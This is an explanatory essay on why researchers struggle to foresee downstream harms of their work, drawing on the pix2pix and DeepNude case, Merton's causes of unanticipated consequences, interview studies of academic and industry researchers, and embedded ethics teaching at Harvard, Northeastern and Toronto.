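# Why technologists struggle to foresee the social consequences of their research, and why ethics training alone may be slow to help

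## What it means to foresee the consequences of research

Foresight about research, also called anticipation, means identifying in advance what a piece of work could plausibly do to people and society, without having to predict which effects will occur. The concern is downstream harm, which comes from the later use of a result, rather than harm to a study's participants. Sociologists have written about the difficulty of foresight since the 1930s, and around 2020 several computing conferences began asking authors to consider the possible effects of their work.

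A method from image processing shows how such harm can come about. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), a team of four at the University of California, Berkeley, described a way to turn one kind of picture into another, and they released software for it called pix2pix. The method trains two neural networks against each other. The generator takes an input, such as a line drawing, and produces a matching photograph. The discriminator sees the drawing with either a real or a generated photograph and learns to tell which it has, while the generator learns to fool it. Earlier systems needed a special design for each task, but pix2pix needed only new pairs of example pictures. The team used the same design to colour black-and-white photographs, turn maps into aerial views and turn daytime scenes into night. Training on 400 pictures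 of building facades took under two hours on a single graphics processor and gave decent results. In a later revision, the researchers described with some pleasure what strangers had done with the code, "far beyond the scope of the original paper", such as turning sketches into cats and Pokémon. They discussed no harmful use there or in their conclusion.

In June 2019 a programmer who called himself Alberto released DeepNude, the first widely known tool for turning a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic nude. According to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, he got the idea after learning that networks like pix2pix could turn daytime photographs into nighttime ones. He built DeepNude on pix2pix's published code and trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women. Users needed no technical skill, and each picture took about 30 seconds. He withdrew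 it within four days after a public outcry. In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 websites that make nude images from uploaded photographs of real people, with over 40 million unique visitors a month. Newer image generators can do the same job, so it would be wrong to attribute those sites to the pix2pix paper alone.

### Unanticipated and unintended

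The classic treatment of the general problem is "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert Merton. He defined a consequence, strictly, as something that would not have happened without the action, but added that in practice what follows depends on both the action and the circumstances. DeepNude, for example, depended on pix2pix, but also on the many nude photographs of women online and a programmer who was short of money. A consequence is unanticipated when the person acting did not foresee it, and it may be welcome or unwelcome.

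Later writers mostly replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended", which changed the meaning. Vance Ricks, in a guide for computing instructors, explains that "unanticipated" implies a lack of knowledge and "unintended" only a lack of intent. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) note in *That's important, but* that unanticipated consequences are always unintended, since nobody can aim at an effect they have not thought of. But an unintended consequence can still be anticipated, as when a person foresees an effect, does not want it, and goes ahead anyway.

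Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that calling consequences "unintended" excuses people who foresaw them and went ahead anyway. They describe a scholar who meets a colleague keen on "smart city" traffic control, which could clear a path for ambulances. She raises mass surveillance, the risk that one hacked control centre could disable a whole city, the environmental damage from the sensors, and the wait patients would still face at the hospital. He replies that there are always unintended consequences. He now knows about every problem she listed, yet he treats them as things nobody could have helped. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", in which the designer claims power over one small domain and helplessness about the rest. They also draw on the policy scholar Frank de Zwart, who argued in 2015 that confusing unintended with unforeseen consequences also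 suits people who study government, because if policymakers were merely ignorant, no one has to explain why they went ahead in full knowledge.

The story is a composite of conversations the two authors have had over the years, so it illustrates the excuse but is not evidence of how often people use it. Ricks warns that an outcome that seems obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious at the time. This concern applies to pix2pix, where the objections came after the damage, but not to the scholar in the coffee shop, who speaks before the city has built anything. As a compromise, Do and colleagues keep the popular word "unintended" but define it to include effects that researchers could have foreseen.

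In the DeepNude case, the Berkeley team did not intend their code to be used for fake nudes, and nothing in their account of how people used it suggests that they anticipated this. Alberto did anticipate the harm, whatever he intended. He told Vice that he had always asked himself, "Can it hurt someone?"

### Merton's five causes

Merton gave five reasons why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. Parvin and Pollock list three, because they treat values as part of interest and leave out his fifth.

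Ignorance covers both facts that nobody has and facts that nobody has looked for. Looking takes time and energy, which Merton thought people could reasonably spend on other things. When Isola and colleagues released their code, they had no way of knowing who would download it. Better information soon became available, though. Synced (2019), an AI news site, described a 2018 paper in which researchers in Brazil used CycleGAN, a successor to pix2pix, to censor nudity in photographs. CycleGAN learns to translate in both directions at once, so by then a specialist could have worked out from existing facts that training it to cover bodies also trains it to uncover them.

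Error is bad reasoning from the facts one has. Merton's main example was habit, the assumption that what worked before will work again when conditions have changed. Microsoft already had a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, when its researchers released a similar one, Tay, on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people it talked to. Ricks recounts that users taught Tay racist and antisemitic language in less than a day, and Microsoft shut it down. The company later explained that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

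Another obstacle is what Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest", which is wanting an immediate result so badly that one does not consider the other consequences. For an academic, that result is usually the next paper. Do and colleagues interviewed computer scientists, who named the pressure to publish fast as a main barrier to thinking about effects on society.

Even people in no hurry may see no need to consider an act's consequences if their basic values lead them to believe it is right in itself. Merton's example, taken from the sociologist Max Weber, is that Protestants who worked hard and lived plainly out of piety grew rich, and their wealth weakened their piety. In science, the corresponding belief is that knowledge is always good. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a fast program for detecting objects in images, once held this belief. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon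 Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) quotes him as embarrassed to have thought research "objectively moral and good no matter what the subject is".

Self-defeating prediction differs from the other cases because somebody does foresee an effect, and announcing it changes what people do. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged them to organise and so made the forecast less true. Computer security relies on this effect. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses into network addresses, one that would have let attackers send people to fake sites. He privately warned the companies concerned, and they released fixes together before he published the details. This effect makes foresight hard to measure, because years later a warning that worked can look much like a false alarm.

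More information helps with ignorance. It does much less for a researcher whose deadline, or whose faith in science, has already closed the question.

### Noticing, judging and acting

Foreseeing an effect is only the first step towards preventing it. The researcher also has to judge whether the effect would be wrong and then act, which might mean changing the design, holding back the code, warning somebody or stopping the work. In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest proposed a similar scheme for moral behaviour in general, but he split acting into wanting to do the right thing and managing to do it. People can fail at any one of these steps while doing well at the others.

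Alberto noticed that his program could hurt people, but he had trouble judging whether to go ahead. He gave Vice three arguments for doing so: Photoshop could already produce such pictures, the technology was within everyone's reach, and somebody else would make the program within a year. But the program reduced the skill and time that each picture took in Photoshop. The third argument is harder to dismiss, because in Merton's strict sense a person causes only what would not have happened otherwise. If a rival really was a year behind, Alberto caused a year of DeepNude. That is still a harm, and the rival could have made the same argument about him. Alberto also had failed start-ups behind him and wanted an income from the algorithm. He was already asking who might get hurt, so a lesson that taught him only to ask that question would have changed nothing.

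Redmon managed all three, though late. He had introduced YOLO in 2016. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped research on computer vision because its military uses and the privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore", in a message reproduced in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. By his own account he had seen the impact of his work, which is different from foreseeing it. Others in the field questioned whether quitting was right, or whether the question was his to answer. Synced reported that Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto argued that predicting social effects takes expertise and should be left to specialists, which Redmon called a really bad argument. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, thought Redmon might have done more good by using his standing in the field to raise awareness. Redmon's decision ended his own involvement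 but did not stop the software's development, and other developers published a fourth version of YOLO two months later.

Ethics teaching mostly helps with noticing and judging, since students learn to see an ethical question in a technical choice and to reason about it. Methods can also help with noticing. An impact assessment, for example, is a structured procedure for listing uses, the people they affect, possible harms and responses. It leads researchers to consider cases they would not have thought of, but they still have to judge those cases themselves. Incentives and rules mainly affect whether researchers act on their judgments, but also whether they set aside time to look for consequences. Better answers to ethical cases at the end of a course are therefore only weak evidence of what the same people will do at work.

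### What an ethics board reviews

Many researchers in the United States already go through ethics review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that looks at a study's risks to the people who take part in it, so the review can miss problems like these. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the rule that governs federally supported research, a human subject is a living individual about whom the researcher obtains information, either by dealing with that person or from identifiable private records or specimens. A new algorithm that involves no such person falls outside the rule.

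Even for research the rule covers, a review board weighing risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule gives effects on public policy as an example. The limit is probably there because a committee able to refuse a study over its political implications would have a great deal of power over what universities are free to study.

The pix2pix paper shows how little this leaves for a board to review. Its only participants were paid crowdworkers, about 50 for each method, who looked at pairs of images for a second apiece and guessed which one was fake. A board could have considered whether viewing images such as aerial photographs might harm these workers, but what strangers would later do with the code was outside its remit. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists for 30 to 45 minutes each, and a board classed their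 project as exempt. The rule does not assign any board to review how those scientists' inventions might affect the public.

IRB approval is therefore no evidence that anyone has thought about downstream harm, and people who want researchers to think about it disagree over what is missing. Some say researchers need ethics teaching, which would help them foresee more consequences and weigh them better. Others think researchers are willing enough but have no usable method for turning good intentions into specific tasks. A third group blames incentives and rules, and expects researchers to keep setting the question aside as long as careers depend on papers and nobody demands an answer. The last view is that foresight comes mostly from the experience of releasing work and seeing what people do with it.

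## What researchers say in interviews about anticipating consequences

All four views rest on assumptions about what researchers do now, and the evidence on that comes mostly from interviews. The fullest accounts of computing come from two studies, one in universities and the other in companies.

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors, in fields ranging from robotics to computer security. All had some industry experience, and nine had released a product to the public. The interviewers asked whether and how participants considered unintended consequences, what got in the way and what would help.

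In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) report on hour-long sessions they held between June and August 2023 with 25 researchers from 12 technology companies, most of which were very large. The researchers publish in academic journals and conferences, but product teams at their own companies may also use their work. Each session combined an interview with work on a draft impact assessment that Deng and her colleagues were designing.

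### Thinking about harm afterwards

All 20 academics interviewed by Do and colleagues said that considering unintended consequences was important, but none did it proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They mostly considered consequences when they had to, such as for a grant application, an IRB application or a conference's ethics statement. Otherwise the question came up by chance, when someone voiced a doubt in a lab meeting.

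Do and colleagues found no interviewee who looked for consequences as a regular step in a project, but some did describe foresight. One doctoral student recalled that his adviser had turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses, and a postdoc said that earlier trouble had taught her to anticipate problems.

Eighteen of the 20 researchers could describe at least one unintended consequence of their own work. A doctoral student put a demonstration of her language software online and did not expect many people to play with it. The public fed it more than a million inputs meant to make it fail, and she spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter. An assistant professor learned while testing a content-sharing application that some users found certain material inappropriate, so he spent more time on moderation than he had planned. Another doctoral student read objections on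 Reddit that had never occurred to her, and changed research topics as a result.

The figure of 18 counts these cases equally, though they differ considerably in seriousness. It also partly reflects the choice of participants, since Do and colleagues wanted people whose work had reached the public or could do so. Even so, nearly all of these researchers knew from experience that their work could have unexpected consequences. Thirteen said the experience had changed a later decision, leading them to adjust or drop a project, find a new question or consult an expert. Yet none had begun routinely anticipating consequences, which suggests that experience alone may not produce foresight.

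The company researchers described a similar imbalance. One participant's team scheduled several brainstorming sessions for each project, and the team lead wrote up the resulting benefits. The team relied on "spontaneous conversations about what might go wrong in one meeting" for possible harms. Another participant called such talk "side chatter".

### Passing the question on

Do and colleagues noticed that many participants handed responsibility for anticipating consequences to someone or something else, usually without meaning to, and they describe four ways this happened.

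Some participants left the question of consequences to other people, or felt that nobody in their position could answer it. One student had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. Do and colleagues record that he had not anticipated this effect, but he had reconciled himself to it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". His explanation suggests that the funder had anticipated it. Do and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study of contributors to open-source deepfake software, who felt unable to control what others did with their code because free use is a core principle of open source.

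Others trusted the ethics board. Five interviewees said they relied on the IRB application to alert them to unintended consequences, although that is not its job. One of the five pointed out that the board considers only the individual participants in a study. A sixth interviewee asked, "The whole point of the IRB is that we're doing things ethically, right?"

Good intentions also reassured people. A professor of natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text and speech) said that her research set out to reduce an existing problem, so "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". *Societal Readiness Thinking Process 2.0* (2025), a study of research and innovation projects, found the same confidence outside computing. Most participants were sure that their projects would do good, though they had not carried out any anticipation. One stated that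 the planned developments "will be positive for the nature". But aims are a poor guide to effects, as in the case of Isola and colleagues, who wanted to colour photographs and draw maps.

Finally, many participants doubted that their work mattered enough to do harm. One student said that anybody who wanted to generate fake news at scale would probably not have used his group's model. Nearly all described their research as an early stage that might lead to something later, but none could say at what stage a project would need checking. This surprised Do and colleagues because the participants did applied work and had all had some contact with industry.

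Many of the company researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed believed that research affects society only when it becomes part of a product. They thought about harm when they knew that a product team would use their work. Otherwise, one said, "this conversation can wait". A participant who speeds up graphics software saw no need to think about society, because the results were tools for other researchers. That reasoning overlooks how DeepNude came about, through published code and without a product team at the university.

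Some researchers also complained, fairly, that non-disclosure agreements between teams prevented them from finding out whether a product team had adopted their work. One said that after the handover "you basically lose control", and another wanted to join the early meetings to flag possible harms. Five participants said outright that product teams should have the main responsibility.

The researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed gave discouraging accounts of product teams. One development group built face recognition into tools for the company's own workers and disregarded the researchers' suggested guidelines. In another case, researchers published a paper on the limitations of their AI models, then learned that the product team had already built the work into new features to meet a quarterly goal. Deng and colleagues heard only the researchers' side. But if these accounts are accurate,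 researchers wait for product teams to look for harm, while product teams go ahead without learning what the researchers know.

Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, found the same attitude among 16 people in the United States who make chatbots, robots and other AI that imitates human communication. They interviewed and surveyed each person twice. One participant left the question of whether disabled people could use the systems to the product team, and another expected accessibility to come with commercialisation. A third said, "We weren't UI people; we were ML people", meaning that the group built machine learning models and left user interfaces to others.

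### What researchers take the question to mean

Some researchers do not pass the question on because they believe they have already answered it. Of the 25 company researchers, 23 confused downstream harm with research integrity or the welfare of study participants. When Deng and colleagues asked for an example of a team trying to assess negative effects on society, one interviewee described protecting the privacy of participants in a study abroad. Some people who work on responsible AI were confused in the same way. As a result, a team that protects its participants' data can sincerely report that it has dealt with the ethics of its project.

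The confusion was also easy to correct. Once the interviewer clarified the question, the participant who had talked about privacy realised that the whole team had been mixing up the two ideas in its meetings. A computational biologist could at first think of only one harm, bioweapons, and trusted the government to notice anyone making them. A researcher at a financial technology firm relied on its lawyers and security engineers. Both found possible accidental misuses of their work when they went through the draft assessment. So they could see such effects but needed someone to ask the right question. A single session cannot show whether they would ask it themselves on their next project.

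Scientists in molecular systems engineering, which builds materials and cell-like systems out of molecules, drew much the same boundary. For *How Do Molecular Systems Engineering Scientists Frame the Ethics of Their Research?*, Leonel da Silva, Blasimme and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 researchers in the United States and Europe, most of them professors, in 2021 and 2022. Many equated ethics with regulation, or with safe and reproducible work. They thought ethics was relevant to clinical trials and animal experiments, but that it was too early to consider it in their own projects, which they did not regard as involving living things.

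Others regarded ethics as a subject for specialists. A biophysicist thought such problems should be discussed once the field had grown large enough for funders and reviewers to pay attention. A physicist said that what scientists create "doesn't have this label being bad or being good", a view close to the faith in knowledge that Redmon gave up.

Ethical concerns could change the work when researchers saw an issue as theirs to consider. One professor's group was building robots driven by living heart muscle, and the best cells for this came from newborn rats. When a student refused to kill the animals, the group switched to different cells.

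The wording of the questions may explain part of this result. One question asked about ethical complications that people working on the project might face, which draws attention to conduct in the laboratory rather than effects on society. Scientists could also have views on the later uses of an invention without thinking of them as "ethics". Still, Leonel da Silva and colleagues coded each interview in full, and they note that studies of life scientists from 2006 and 2012 described a similar lack of awareness.

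Rizvi and colleagues asked more directly about broader impact. The effect they had in mind was that bots built to seem human could shape people's ideas of how humans communicate. For example, one participant thought text-only conversation "overly robotic", but many autistic people prefer to communicate in text and are already compared to robots. Twelve of the 16 participants did not discuss how their work might affect later users or developers. They knew that designs spread, since some had borrowed from ChatGPT's interface or from the expressive bird in the language-learning app Duolingo, but they did not consider that others might borrow from theirs. Fewer people would probably have missed a more familiar harm, such as invasion of privacy, which several participants raised unprompted or had already worked on.

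Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 researchers in one European internet measurement group for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*. The group's work includes scanning every reachable network to see how it responds. Asking permission would have meant writing to some 60,000 network administrators, so the researchers took precautions instead. They tried scans in the laboratory first, limited how fast they sent traffic, and published contact details so that annoyed operators could reach them. Like the other researchers, they mostly considered harm from the study itself. But one also foresaw that data from a scan, if made public, "would be a wonderful target list for the bad guys".

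Security researchers seem to think along similar lines. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), most participants defined ethics as avoiding harm to people from the study or its publication. These fields probably have working habits for avoiding harm because researchers learn of their mistakes quickly. A careless scan can crash a system, and its owner can complain the same day. By contrast, the code for pix2pix had been public for more than two years when DeepNude appeared, and the women in DeepNude's pictures had no reason to know of the Berkeley laboratory behind pix2pix.

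### No method and little time

Researchers who did consider the social consequences of their work often did not know how to anticipate them. An assistant professor told Do and colleagues that he wanted a guideline for judging when a project might have serious consequences and which outside expert to bring in. A student about to release a computer vision demonstration wanted to know how much testing was enough. Others asked for a checklist, model papers or a collection of past mistakes. Fantus and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded that developers of medical AI recognise serious ethical challenges but lack structured training, resources and institutional support.

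Tools of this kind already existed, including Envisioning Cards, which prompt designers to think about a technology's long-term effects on different people, and the Tarot Cards of Tech, which serve a similar purpose. None of the 20 academics reported using any such tool, though it is unclear whether they had tried the tools and rejected them or had never heard of them. Do and colleagues point out that most of these tools target product designers, take a lot of time and do not always suit research, which may have no definite use to imagine. Deng and colleagues hoped to fill this gap with their own template, which they then tried out with interns.

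Researchers also had trouble learning from one another. One assistant professor looked for warnings in papers on similar work and often found none. Two participants discovered consequences only after publication and felt obliged to tell readers. To revise the papers, they would have had to retract them or add substantial new research, so the warnings never appeared.

Participants also described pressure to publish. An assistant professor admitted that stopping to think about consequences conflicted with his wish to keep going and get results. A student said that his group dealt with technical obstacles first, and that consequences were never among them. According to an associate professor, researchers in AI and machine learning can go from a new project to a written paper in three months. Participants who complained of these incentives said that nobody rewarded them for thinking about society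 and that it took time from work that counted, though they did not say that anyone had forbidden it.

In companies, researchers felt the pressure in dealing with their managers. A junior researcher working on software for swapping faces in images noticed that people might misuse it, especially users under 18. The researcher thought the problem was serious but said nothing, not wanting to be "a buzz killer" while the manager was so enthusiastic. Another participant said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made people reluctant to raise harms with their managers. A third described an image algorithm that treated gender as strictly male or female. The team was not comfortable releasing it until they had addressed the problem, but the product manager wanted it out quickly.

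Six of the 16 makers of human-like AI named their organisation's priorities as an obstacle to accessible design, making it the most common answer. Time and funding each came up only once.

Deng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Rubambiza and others, which found that computing researchers may care a good deal about their effect on society but compromise to satisfy collaborators, funders and reviewers. If so, some of the indifference that other interviewers recorded may come from many small concessions.

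### Students, advisers and ethics courses

Doctoral students do much of the work in university laboratories, and those interviewed described themselves as badly placed to see its consequences. Five of the students in Do and colleagues' study relied on their advisers to foresee them. One worked largely alone and had hardly anyone else to ask. Another assumed that his adviser, having spent years in the field and learned its norms, had already realised what might go wrong.

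The advisers were less sure of themselves. A new faculty member felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Another doubted that he could reason about a project's ethics without being well educated in the subject. A full professor said that junior faculty lacked the time and clarity of mind, and he did not blame them.

Do and colleagues report that several faculty members thought the ethics courses most students now take were sufficient preparation for the ethical problems of research. They cite three participants for this, but their table lists one of the three as a doctoral student, so the belief may be rarer among professors than their wording implies.

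Students and advisers can therefore each assume that the other is considering the consequences, because the student expects the adviser to object to a harmful idea and the adviser trusts the student's ethics course. This sometimes works, as with the adviser who turned down a harmful idea. But it requires at least one of them to look for possible harms, and none of the participants, senior or junior, did so routinely.

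The interviews also contain some evidence in favour of the courses. An assistant professor who works on accessibility described a student who used material from an ethics class to point out important considerations he had overlooked. The professor of natural language processing who saw no need to worry about her own research was more hopeful about the new generation. She found them more concerned, perhaps because of a class at university. These are only two recollections, and Do and colleagues' table of participants does not list who had taken such a course. The students who felt lost may have had no ethics teaching, or may have had some and not found it helpful.

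### Worries about the field as a whole

Researchers speak quite differently about AI in general. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eleven worked, or had worked, at the companies building the most advanced systems, so some were describing a danger that their current or former employers contribute to.

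Surveys reach a wider group than interviews. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 46% of AI practitioners took a negative view of AI's present effect on society, compared with 83% of the public, and 51% expected a negative effect in future, compared with 77% of the public. The paper suggests that practitioners with negative views may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. Researchers also differ in what worries them most. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the most common main worry was malicious use, chosen by only 11% of researchers.

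These people do seem able to imagine harm. About half of the practitioners in the 2026 survey thought that AI was doing more harm than good, while many of the academics Do and colleagues met thought their own projects were too small or too well meant to cause any. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a person could easily hold both beliefs, because many projects that each look harmless can together cause a large harm. Worrying about AI in general also gives a researcher nothing specific to change in a given project.

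Even specialists in AI risk may have little direct evidence of how AI affects people. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers agreed that studies of human participants are valuable, but many lacked time, money or access to participants. Those with a technical background valued such studies less and worked less often with other disciplines. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human research, so the rest of the field may value it even less.

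### How far to trust the interviews

Nobody in these studies is a random member of a profession, as the ways of finding them make clear.

| Study | Interviewed | How the interviewers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | 20 academics | Emails to researchers whose web pages and papers showed suitable applied work |
| Deng and colleagues | 25 company researchers | Direct contacts, company mailing lists and referrals |
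| Rizvi and colleagues | 16 makers of human-like AI | A pool of 154 professionals, community groups, social media and referrals |
| Leonel da Silva and colleagues | 24 molecular engineers | 65 invitations, based on publications and referrals |
| Amin and colleagues | 16 internet researchers | An invitation to all 26 researchers in one department |
| Field and colleagues | 25 AI researchers | 182 invitations, based on publications, workshops and contacts |

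People with no interest in the subject can ignore the recruitment email, so the volunteers in most of these studies were probably more thoughtful about ethics than their colleagues, and the interviews may understate the problem. The sample of AI researchers is skewed in a more specific way. Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about AI that improves itself, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of how many AI researchers share the concern.

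A sample of 20 academics is too small to show precisely how common a habit is. Even if Do and colleagues had drawn theirs at random and found that none routinely anticipated consequences, the true share who do could still be as high as about one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. Interviews like these are better for finding the range of reasons people give than for counting how many people hold them. Do and colleagues stopped recruiting when new conversations no longer added much, which is a sensible way to find that range but doesn't help with counting.

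The answers are also self-reports on a subject where most people would like to look responsible. Do and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated their concern and played down the trouble they had caused. All 20 called anticipation important, but this is weak evidence because it would have been hard to say anything else to an interviewer who was studying it. The admission by 14 of them that they gave it too little time or none is stronger evidence, because it does them no credit. The interviewers had made this easier to admit by presenting the topic as new and by asking about the habits of whole laboratories.

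A survey of biologists suggests that researchers can judge themselves too generously. For *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) questioned 127 life scientists at a prestigious American university, all of whom directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living things or viruses. Most felt responsible for managing the risks and were positive about their own efforts to do so, yet most fell short of what was expected of them.

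Company researchers had more to lose by speaking. In 11 of Deng and colleagues' sessions, which included conversations with outside experts and interns, the participant declined to be recorded. Two of the three interviewers named on the paper were affiliated with Microsoft Research, so a participant from a rival firm might reasonably have held something back.

The interviews are weakest as evidence about causes, and all four views about what is missing are causal claims. Participants blamed deadlines, missing guidelines, inexperience and a lack of outside perspectives, so each view can find support in the same transcripts. But Do and colleagues asked directly about barriers and about what would help, and people who are asked for barriers will name some. It is also more comfortable to say you had no time than to say you did not care enough, and people are likely to tell an interviewer who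 brings a draft template that researchers need one. To learn which obstacle matters most, somebody has to remove one for some researchers and see what they do differently.

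## The case for ethics teaching

Supporters of ethics teaching think that researchers neglect social consequences mainly because they never practised thinking about them. A computing student spends years learning to make programs fast and correct, but may study ethics in only one separate course or not at all. If that student becomes a professor who considers social effects only when a grant application requires it, supporters attribute this to the training and propose changing it.

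Computing degrees could include more ethics teaching. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, cites a review of 250 computing programmes, a third of which required a separate ethics course. In a different sample of 100 American bachelor's programmes, 55% required some ethics teaching, including lessons inside other courses. *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum* points out that the 2023 guidelines for computing degrees ask for more, with ethics topics in every substantive area of the subject.

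### Why Harvard moved ethics into technical courses

Harvard's programme, Embedded EthiCS, grew out of two elective courses that combined ethics with computing methods. Students had asked for these courses, so they probably cared more about ethics than most of their classmates. But Grosz and colleagues (2019) report in *Embedded EthiCS* that even the committed students "quickly lost sight of these considerations when engaged in a technical design task".

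These students had the knowledge and the goodwill, but their attention was on other things. A separate ethics course does little about that, because students don't practise ethics while they are designing. Grosz and her colleagues decided that students should practise both at once, often enough to make it a habit. Merton blamed habit for some failures of foresight, but the Harvard programme relies on it, in the hope that people who have always considered ethics while designing will continue to do so at work.

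Embedded ethics adds a short module to an existing technical course, usually one or two class meetings and an assignment. A philosopher, who is an advanced doctoral student or a postdoc, designs the module with the professor who teaches the course. The Harvard team tried this in 14 courses between spring 2017 and spring 2018. The professor's part typically takes about three hours, and a philosopher can prepare and teach three or four modules a term by working 14 to 20 hours a week. Grosz and colleagues expect the effect to build up as students meet ethical questions in course after course, and do not expect any single module to produce an ethical designer. They also advise professors to attend the session and count the assignment towards the grade, so that students do not treat the module as optional.

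Departments can start quickly, since they need no new course and no new professor. Matthew Kopec, who directs the programme, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* that his team can train groups from other universities in a week. The founders once had to talk computer scientists into accepting a module, but by November 2025 the programme could not meet demand. Extending the approach is harder, because every module needs a philosopher who has learned enough of the technical material. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a paper on training through group role-play, cites Shapiro and others on the difficulty of covering enough courses for students to connect ethics with what they are learning.

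### From a technical topic to a design choice

One pilot module was part of an introductory machine learning course, where students write programs that learn to make decisions from past examples. The usual measure of success is accuracy, and the module was meant to show why an accurate program can still be unjust.

The philosopher first presented theories of what makes discrimination wrong, then described an employer whose hiring procedure produced results that correlated with applicants' race. The employer had a sound business reason for the procedure, but the procedure was also a product of past injustice. Students used two kinds of theory to discuss whether this was discrimination. Under an anti-classification theory, discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by a trait such as race, so an employer who never looks at race may have done nothing wrong. Under an anti-subordination theory,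 it is wrong because it keeps a disadvantaged group down, which the same employer may be doing unintentionally.

The class then applied the distinction to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and informs judges' decisions. People had argued publicly about whether it was fair, using different mathematical definitions of fairness. In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that such definitions generally conflict.

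A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose half the people in one group would reoffend, and a fifth of those in another. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the people who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags would reoffend. Out of 100 people in the first group, it flags 50, including 10 of the 50 who would not reoffend. Out of 100 in the second, it flags 20, including 4 of the 80 who would not reoffend. People who would not reoffend therefore have a 20% risk of being flagged in the first group and a 5% risk in the second. The designer can equalise this risk only by letting one of the two 80% rates differ between the groups, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program makes no mistakes.

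For the assignment, students design a hiring algorithm that reduces the disadvantage to some groups while still producing good results in the labour market, and they defend their choices. Grosz and colleagues found that students used to problems with one correct answer often struggle when several are acceptable. But the exercise makes it hard to keep treating a fairness measure as a technical detail, because the choice of measure determines who is harmed by the algorithm's mistakes.

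Other lessons start from the people affected. In a lesson plan from Embedded EthiCS (2023), students imagine building a social media platform that nudges users away from toxic posts. Small groups spend 20 minutes on a worksheet about the platform's users (direct stakeholders), the people it affects who don't use it (indirect stakeholders), and what each group values. The whole class then discusses the case for 35 minutes. The lesson introduces value-sensitive design, an approach in which designers work out early whose values a system will serve or damage.

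### Northeastern and Toronto

Northeastern University in Boston bases its modules on the same approach and calls them values analysis. In *Value Analysis Design*, Ricks (2023) reasons that technology comes from human imagination, all technology involves design, design involves choosing among options, and choices reflect values. Northeastern University's *Information Ethics in the Khoury College of Computer Sciences Curriculum* adds that a system cannot succeed, even technically, if its design ignores the society around it.

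The argument is a good reply to a student who says "I'm just building a robot here", a remark that one of Harvard's philosophers reports hearing fairly often. It establishes that a technical choice involves ethics, but it doesn't tell the designer how much or what the consequences will be. The pix2pix team valued a general method that would work on any kind of picture. Someone trained to examine that value might have wondered who else would find such a method useful, but would still have had to imagine a user like Alberto. The university's evaluation, *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), reports positive results, though it also says that embedding had spread faster than evidence for it had accumulated. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), most courses judge their effect by students' self-reported satisfaction and awareness.

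The University of Toronto has the largest embedded ethics programme by enrolment. It began in 2020 with 400 students. By 2023–24, computing courses with ethics modules had more than 8,000 enrolments, according to the university's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* now reports over 10,000 a year, with roughly 9,000 in computing and close to 2,000 in other fields. These are enrolments, so a student who takes two such courses counts twice. The university planned for every computing undergraduate to meet modules in at least one or two courses a year. At about two hours of class time per module, that is roughly 8 to 16 hours over a four-year degree, plus preparation and assignments.

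Toronto's modules also end in design choices. After learning how to make a game compelling, students discuss addiction and consider different reward systems or an automatic turn-off. Steve Engels, who teaches the course, says projects can lead students to focus on the final product, and that the module gave them a chance to stop and reflect. His experience matches what the Harvard team saw in its electives. Instructors also invent stakeholders with names, pictures and backstories, so students can argue for a position without revealing their own.

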